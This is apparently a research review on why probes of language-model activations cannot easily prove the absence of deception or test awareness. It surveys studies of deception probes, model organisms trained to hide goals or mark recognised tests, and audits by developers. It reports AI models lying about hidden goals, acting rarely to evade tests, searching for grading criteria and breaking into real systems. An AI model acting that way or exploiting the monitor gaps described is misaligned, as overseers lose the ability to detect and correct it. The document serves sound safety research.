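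However, requiring every layer to pass reduces the power of the overall test. If each layer's test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model with no signal passes all 32 less than 0.1% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the true pass rate would be higher. If each layer's test fails such a model at most 0.625% of the time, the model has at least an 80% chance of passing overall, whatever the correlations. For a fixed probe at each layer and the 52% margin, meeting that limit raises the number of examples needed from 3,900 to about 10,700.

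Even if every layer passes the test separately, the layers together may carry information about the label, unless the bound is on mutual information and R covers all token positions. For instance, the sign of one value at layer 10 and the sign of another at layer 20 might each be unrelated to the label, but match when the label is yes and differ when it is no.

Weak signals from many layers can also add up. If each of 32 layers had an AUROC of 0.55 and their noise were independent, a probe that combined them would have an AUROC of 0.76. Hollinsworth and colleagues have already used two kinds of deception probe that average separate scores from six layers, and two that use the layers' activations jointly. A certificate that covers linear combinations of layers has to treat all 32 activations as one vector of 131,072 numbers. Under the same Gaussian assumptions and with a known covariance,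 ruling out an AUROC of 0.55 for that vector would take about 107,000 examples per class.

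## What classifier probes have shown about deception and test awareness

Papers on probes for deception and test awareness mostly report how often a probe succeeds. To claim that a concept is absent, a team needs to know how often the probe misses it when it is present. How strongly a null result supports that claim depends on this miss rate, whether the result is a single reply that raises no alarm or a score near chance over many replies. Published miss rates range from a few per cent to 100%, and much of the difference comes from the probes' training data.

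### A deception probe and the value of its null readings

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They gave Llama-3.3-70B simple factual statements as if the model had written them, each once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They recorded the activations at every token except the last five, which kept the probe from learning whether the finished statement was true. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the model had received.

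They tested this probe on longer scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After Cooney and colleagues corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

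That correction matters a great deal for claims of absence, because it raises the miss rate from 5% to 27%. Suppose one reply in ten is deceptive. A reply that raises no alarm then has a 0.6% chance of being deceptive if the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies, and a 2.9% chance if it catches 73.2%. Because probes tend to miss whole kinds of deception, a long run of replies without an alarm is much weaker evidence that deception is absent than it would be if the misses were independent.

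### Failures on new kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984 to 0.374, with the lowest score on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. Yet linear probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Quirks of the datasets may explain some of these high scores, but the linear probes could read the label almost perfectly on those nine, regardless of how the original probe scored.

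The wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer only 3%. In one error, the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, responded to an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The paper suggests that the probe may react to replies that are improper for the role.

Probes also transfer poorly among the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. On five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one kind of deception (role-play, insider trading or deliberate underperformance) had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples of that kind, but 0.47 on the other two kinds. The second mean is close to chance partly because scores above and below chance cancel out. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on deliberate underperformance,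 so reversing their output would have given 0.73 to 0.84. But a team would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know that it should reverse the output, and with those it could train a better probe. The small models also read replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model instead of writing their own, so the test concerns deception by another model.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) attributes such failures to narrow training data. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98, even on unseen styles. The models therefore still encoded the information that the original probes failed to detect.

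*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reaches a similar conclusion. The directions that a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training set, while other directions carry over to new data. On an insider-trading dataset, using a language model to select the directions that seemed likely to transfer closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one whose directions were chosen with hindsight. On deliberate underperformance, it closed only 25%.

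### Proxies for deception

A probe can also learn the wrong concept and still pass every check on data like its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match in ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials might have learned either. If it had learned the prescribed answer, it would rank every rival trial backwards, because there the two are always opposites. This may explain the near-zero AUROCs the paper reports for probes trained only on compliant contexts.

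A probe can pass validation on honest replies and still fail on deceptive ones. Under one version of the instructions, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. However, the game is very simple, and because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may only be detecting a copy of the input.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether eight published probes rely on proxies. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the role-play instruction alone reveals which answer is false, they also ran a version in which both the true and false answers followed that instruction. In a separate test, the false answer obeyed a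 formatting instruction and the true one broke it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the published probes and a new one, with true answers as the positive examples.

| Training data | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | False answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
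| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts in a chat, plus instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the published probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies falsehood because developers train models to be honest. A model that lies because someone told it to would look truthful to such a probe. The new probe avoids this error because its training data include false answers that obey an instruction.

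A probe can pass such tests and still rely on proxies. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on this test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more proxies to find.

### Deception without false statements

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss true but misleading replies like Bronston's. Berger trained truth probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. Probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79% to 84% of the lies but only 47% to 57% of the misleading answers. They also flagged 18% to 28% of the honest ones. On Gemma, the probe was only about 1.6 times as likely to leave an honest answer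 unflagged as a misleading one, so a null reading was very weak evidence of honesty.

When trained on short dialogues instead, the probes detected between 64% and 82% of misleading answers, which was an improvement, and false alarms fell to between 5% and 19%. On one model, though, detection of lies fell from 79% to 65%. Some of the misleading answers are also odd. For example, one answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is closer to changing the subject. The models only read these answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model that is choosing to mislead.

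### Better results from more data and more expressive probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results in October 2026 by enlarging both the training set and the probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. Their largest kind of probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

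Across eight models with planted goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues. In their own earlier tests, the Goldowsky-Dill recipe performed close to chance, and the best probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of only 0.65. A null reading from those earlier probes was therefore almost no evidence that a model wasn't lying, even though a better probe could often detect these models' lies.

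The eighth model shows how a probe can correctly find no deception in a reply even though the model has a hidden goal. Hollinsworth et al. trained the model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of its denials to free customers, no more than its false alarm rate. Hollinsworth et al. suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free customers, in which case the probe was correct. But a developer who tested the model only as a free customer could have wrongly concluded that it had no hidden goal.

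They give a similar explanation for the AUROC of 0.63. That model does badly on maths questions in English and denies it, but may not represent its denial as false. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This is weaker support than it seems, because the example makes the denial contradict the transcript, which is what they had trained the probe to detect. If every miss can be explained by a missing belief, no null result can count against the probe.

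### Probes for test awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built test-awareness probes for Llama-3.3-70B. For one of them, they asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated, supplied the answer "yes" or "no" themselves, and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers over many pairs. They repeated this with other training sets at all 80 layers, making 480 probes in total. The best probe from each training set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the best layers on the same benchmark.

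The probe used for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that saw only the length of the prompt. Hewitt and Liang introduced a similar check, the control task, in 2019 for probes of grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, to see how much of the probe's success could come from memorising words. Control tasks guard against wrongly concluding that a model has a concept, but not against wrongly concluding that it lacks one. When a probe fails on the real labels, we can't tell from its score on random ones whether the concept is missing or the probe is unsuited to finding it.

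Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to four deception datasets. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the underperformance prompts as tests, but only 37% of the prompts in a set called AI Liar. They suggest that the AI Liar prompts resemble real situations more closely. The model may also have recognised more of these prompts as tests than the probe detected, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

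In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), the misses are easier to diagnose. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and real chat messages as deployment. She then varied the format separately from the source:

| Share of prompts that the probe classified as tests | Usual training | Training with formats balanced |
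|---|---|---|
| Test prompts in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. It flagged none of the casual test prompts, while another linear probe at the same layer, the balanced probe, flagged all of them. The balanced probe may also have relied partly on a proxy, because the casual test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues and were in its training data. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. By the usual formula, a team could be 95% confident that each probe flags fewer than 0.33% of such prompts. That bound is tight, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model recognises the prompts as tests.

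Reading a model's outputs can't replace probing it. Heidari and colleagues had another model judge 3,000 outputs from each of six models for signs of test awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, although probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. A prompt's probe score also hardly predicted whether the model would mention testing. The score and the mentions shared less than 0.04 nats of information, about as much as when a random direction replaced the probe's. Even so, adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention testing more often in all four where they tried it.

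In Nemotron 49B, one of the six models, the probe's score at the last token was close to chance after the earliest layers. Averaging the score over all the prompt's tokens separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers as well. Probing only the last token in those layers would have missed this difference.

### Whether test awareness grows with model size

If test awareness grew predictably with model size, a developer could argue that a small model probably lacks it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows as a power law, based on a fit to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper excluded Qwen models because their results were anomalous, and it linked the anomalies to earlier reports that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

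In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. In Qwen, the best AUROC was 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so some of the variation in Qwen could be noise, but the decline in Gemma is too large for that. Manek criticizes the earlier paper for typically covering only one or two sizes per family, which is not entirely fair because that paper included five sizes of Gemma 3. Because the law fails in two families, it cannot support a claim that a small model lacks test awareness.

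The best layer to probe also varied with model size. It was about 96% of the way through the network in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through in those with 14 and 32 billion. A team that found a good layer in a small model and probed only the corresponding layer in a larger one might get a null result for that reason alone.

Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, despite having the best AUROC in its family. So neither a low probe score nor a wrong answer is enough to show that a model cannot tell test prompts from other prompts.

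### The label problem

All of these scores measure agreement with labels, and for deception the labels are in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may just be playing a fictional character as instructed. And some prompts seem to change what the model takes to be true, in which case it believes its false reply.

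A benchmark that mixes role-play with real deception can give the same score to probes that differ greatly in their value for absence claims. Suppose that half of its "deceptive" examples are role-play and half are real deception, and that the two have nothing in common inside the model. A probe that detects real deception perfectly is at chance on the role-play, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe that detects only role-play also scores 0.75, so the benchmark cannot distinguish them. Yet a null reading from the first probe would be excellent evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone, while the same reading from the second would be no evidence. If every example were role-play, the role-play probe would score 1 and the real-deception probe 0.5.

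Labels for test awareness are easier to get, because they usually record where a prompt came from. But the model may not recognise a benchmark prompt as a test, and it may mistake a real user's question for one. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model thought it was being tested could therefore score worse on these labels than a probe that only detected multiple-choice formatting.

Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain better labels for lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may believe it or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. The team surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies.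 One, trained to assume that the user is female, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says makes the labels more trustworthy, but it is already a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can detect. Cooney et al. distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors could be one auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they could support statements such as "model M does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Such statements are claims of absence, and in June 2026 Cooney et al. judged the strong hope well out of reach. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since detected many of the lies that earlier probes missed. But they too kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's reasoning,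 so their miss rates may not hold for a model that never writes down its hidden belief.

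## Checking that the method would have found the concept

To measure how often its method misses a concept, a team has to try the method on a model known to have the concept, called a positive control. The team has to test the control and the model it wants to certify in exactly the same way, with the same layers, token positions and thresholds, because a bad choice of any of these could produce a null result.

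### Assay sensitivity

Drug trials face the same problem. If patients in a trial improve equally on a new antidepressant and an established one, the new drug may be as good as the old one, or neither may have had any effect in this trial, perhaps because many patients stopped taking their pills. Even antidepressants that work often fail to beat a placebo. A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one. The most direct way to show this is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't show that the new drug works, however narrow its confidence intervals.

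The easiest control for a test on activations is to add an artificial signal. In the earlier test for all linear probes, the margin was a standardised distance of 0.178 between the average yes and no activations. The team can take activations with no signal, shift all the yes activations by that distance and run the test again. The test should then certify the model only about 5% of the time. This control would expose a mistake in the statistics, but not a bad choice of layer or token position, because the team adds the signal at the same layer and position it tests.

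Checking those choices requires a model that has the concept itself. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have some property, such as Cooney and colleagues' 13 deceptive models. Training a useful control is harder for test awareness, because it varies from prompt to prompt and researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

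*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model built to provide such labels. It cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that shows why counting a model's spontaneous remarks is not enough to measure its awareness of being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. But when asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Asking isn't enough either, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have before.

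They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and trained it in two stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. The model now used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. Another language model edited this reasoning out of its transcripts. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 edited transcripts, then to prefer the better version in 31,644 pairs. In half of the pairs, the worse version also had the marker wrong.

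When the system prompt identified the finished model as an X100, the model put the marker in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions, 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages from WildChat, and 5.0% of its answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on all 14 datasets tested. The marker therefore depends on how the model interprets its situation, not only on the question's format. The model seldom mentioned testing in its reasoning, although on exam-style benchmarks it noted that a question looked like a test question in up to 20% of cases.

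The marker covers only some kinds of test awareness. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had suspected the user of wanting to evaluate it than on other prompts. On two benchmarks where the model acts as an agent with tools, the marker appeared in at most 6.3% of cases, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The model is thus a control for recognising exam questions but a poor one for suspecting that someone is testing its obedience, which may be the more dangerous concept.

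### Ten probes that missed it

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They fitted ten linear probes on the original model, so that no probe could learn what the marker meant. Four were average differences in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce real use. The other six were fitted on the original model's reasoning, using its remarks about testing as labels.

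They also tried two other methods. The Jacobian Lens scores words using an activation's average effect on the model's output, and they added up the scores of words about evaluation. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, and they asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

The table gives AUROCs at the most informative position, just before the model starts to reason. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that includes 0.5.

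| Benchmark | Best probe | Probe from 16 prompt pairs | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best Activation Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477* | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512* | 0.494* | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527* | 0.443* | 0.516* | 0.517* |
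| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even the best median, 0.661, overstates how well the probes detect test awareness. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score on BBH may have nothing to do with test awareness. Without BBH, the same probe's median is 0.527. The 0.661 also comes from the best of ten probes at the best of eleven positions.

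The probe built from 16 prompt pairs did no better than chance on three of the four benchmarks when the labels recorded what the model recognised. Heidari and colleagues had more success with the same method, but their labels recorded where each prompt came from. The models also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in results.

A null reading from such a probe is very weak evidence that the model has not recognised a prompt as a test. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.661 means that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate detects only about 14.5% of the prompts that the model recognises as tests. If the chance that the model recognised a particular prompt was 50% beforehand, the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.95), or 47%.

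The probes may have failed partly because they read the activations before the model had recognised anything. But repeated runs of the same prompt usually gave the same result, so whether the marker appears depends largely on the prompt. The probes did little better when they read activations deep into the reasoning, scoring close to chance on WildChat and Triggers and between 0.37 and 0.65 on EvalAwareBench.

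A direction can influence the model's behaviour even when a probe that reads it scores at chance. On EvalAwareBench, the 16-pair probe was at chance, yet pushing activations towards "evaluation" along the same kind of direction at six layers raised the marker rate from 11.7% to 56.4%. Pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.2%. This doesn't prove that the probe was reading the right direction, because the push may create a state that the model rarely enters by itself.

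The experiment covers one model and one training recipe, and a probe fitted to the marker itself might do much better. But a team certifying an ordinary model would have no marker, so it would have to rely on probes like these ten.

### What a perfect record on planted models proves

Suppose a method does much better and detects the concept in all of 20 planted models. If its true miss rate on such models were m, it would detect all 20 with probability (1 − m)^20. This falls to 5% at

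m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 14%. A single miss among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 planted models without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Donnelly and colleagues point out that each model organism is costly to build. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their deception probes on eight models with planted goals, which would give a bound of 31% even with no misses.

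The formula also assumes that the planted models are a random sample of the models the claim covers. Twenty copies of one base model, trained with the same recipe and different random seeds, are closer to one control than to 20. Nobody can draw a random sample of models that acquired a dangerous concept in ordinary training and kept it hidden, so the team has to argue that the planted concepts resemble the real one.

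Whether the real concept resembles the planted ones can matter more than the number of planted models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the concept, the method passes 95% of models without it, and the miss rate on planted models is 14%. A pass then lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to 1.6%. But suppose there is only an even chance that the real concept resembles the planted ones, and that otherwise the method passes models with the concept as often as models without it. A pass then lowers the estimate only to 6.0%. Even with unlimited planted models and no misses, it would still be 5.3%. After the first 20 planted models, the developer would gain more from planting the concept in different ways than from planting it more often.

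The planted signal should also be about as strong as the margin. If a team is prepared to call an AUROC of 0.55 negligible, a control concept that any probe can detect with an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show that the method would detect one at 0.60. Donnelly and colleagues describe their setting as easy in several respects, since the model relies on conspicuous cues and marks its conclusion with a symbol. Further training can also make a probe fail to detect a property that is still present, so the team has to repeat its controls on the weights it intends to deploy.

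### Contexts nobody sampled

A method that never misses can still find nothing if the concept doesn't come up in the sampled contexts. If a signal appears in none of 10,000 randomly sampled contexts, the same formula gives an upper bound on its frequency of 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the signal could occur 3,000 times a day in a service that handles ten million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million contexts, all without the signal.

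An imperfect probe weakens the bound further. If it catches 73% of occurrences, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe did after the correction, finding none in 10,000 contexts allows a rate as high as about 4.1 in 10,000. With a 1% false alarm rate, the probe would also flag about 100 harmless contexts. Someone would have to examine and correctly dismiss each one before the team could say it had found none.

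A model might also escape detection by deliberately misbehaving only rarely. If it misbehaved in one of 100,000 contexts, it would have a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without doing so. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a test of whether models can act rarely on purpose. The model was told to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of coding tasks. In 4,000 attempts with no source of randomness, it never did. With a random identifier in the prompt, it did so twice, and with a suggested method for generating randomness, 18 times. It evidently had trouble hitting the target rate, but 18 in 4,000 is still rare enough that a test of 100 prompts would miss the action 64% of the time.

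If a model chose at random whether to take an action, a probe might have more chances than a behavioural test to detect the relevant concept, because the model would have to consider the action even in the many contexts where it did not take it. But if the concept became active only after a specific trigger, the activations might contain nothing to detect until someone supplied that trigger.

All of these bounds assume that the sample comes from the contexts the claim covers, but that assumption can easily fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three cases where a model had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained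 a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

That search covered transcripts rather than activations, but the same reasoning applies. The four known incidents served as positive controls. The search found all four, but that is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the search would have found a different kind of incident.

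### How developers use internal evidence

Developers already examine activations before and after release, mostly to find problems. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few active "features" from a large learned list. An automated pipeline identified features for a list of concepts that included deception and evaluation awareness. The team sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's peak activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, the team discarded groups with innocent explanations, and people read the most worrying ones. In one case, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found.

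This is a sensible way to find problems, but a claim of absence would need a different kind of validation. The autoencoder read a single layer, and the list covered only concepts that someone had thought of or noticed in earlier transcripts. A weak signal could stay below the threshold, and the sorting could discard a real case. A positive control would have to go through the whole pipeline, because a probe's own miss rate doesn't include cases that later stages discard. Anthropic also cautions that it ran these analyses on early versions of the model, which may not fully represent the final one.

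Anthropic also translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a model together, where one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

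The descriptions can contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they couldn't check readings of test awareness against the truth and instead tested whether the readings changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the inputs to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the method can detect test awareness, but it doesn't show how much the method misses.

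The descriptions could miss a lot. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, so a concept that made up 1% of the variance could be absent from every description and hardly affect the score that training optimises. The method has passed one test on a planted concept, but only in a single model. In that test, AI auditors equipped with the method were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour.

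Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

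Developers make claims of absence about whole models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments not all failing for the same reason. One possible common cause, which the report lists as a limitation, is that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

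METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

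Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that the assessment would have detected a problem if one existed, an ability called assay sensitivity in drug trials. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if the internal readings stay the same.

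## Absence claims that later tests overturned

Researchers have several times taken a probe's failure as a sign that they had removed information from a model, and a stronger test has then found it. The earliest cases concern personal attributes, and later ones concern hazardous knowledge, which the probes missed because they were applied in the wrong place.

### Attributes that seemed to be erased

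Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while keeping the author's race out of its internal representation. The race labels were guesses based on wording and location. A second classifier predicted race from the representation, and training rewarded the network when those predictions were wrong. After 50 passes through the data, this classifier was right on 49.0% of 10,000 balanced tweets.

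Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in training. Without the erasure, the figure was 64.5%, so the erasure had removed some of the information but not all of it. The first classifier probably failed because training kept changing the representation to make it fail, whereas the new one was trained on a fixed representation.

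An equivalence test would not have prevented this mistake, because it guards against small samples but not against a poor probe. With 10,000 examples, the 90% interval around 49.0% runs from 48.2% to 49.8%, so the first classifier would have passed with margins of 48% and 52%. The first classifiers in two similar experiments, on gender and age, would also have passed, though fresh classifiers later reached 58.5% and 57.3%. The first classifier would have failed only in the fourth experiment, where it was 3.9 points away from 50% and a fresh one reached 63.1%.

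In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to erase gender from word vectors so that even nonlinear classifiers could not recover it. They used kernels, which let a linear method work on nonlinear features without computing each one. For two of the seven kernels they tried, erasure reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel to 49%. But a neural network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender with 97% accuracy, whichever of the seven kernels they had used.

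One of the failed classifiers, which used a sigmoid kernel, would have passed a simple positive control on unedited vectors. It identified gender more than 99% of the time from those vectors, but only 49% of the time after each of the seven erasures. A positive control therefore has to contain the concept in the form that might survive the editing.

More recent erasure methods aim to make the representation fully independent of the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that earlier nonlinear methods, including two that retrain the language model itself, leave attributes partly recoverable. Their method minimises a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only when representation and attribute are independent. To estimate it from a finite sample, they must assume that any dependence is smooth. *Fundamental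 Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but only if the representation takes finitely many values and their distribution is known. Both methods therefore rely on the same kinds of assumption as upper bounds on the mutual information.

### The probe result on hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with an unlearning method, then called CUT and now usually RMU. The method trains a model so that its activations change on hazardous text but not on ordinary text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

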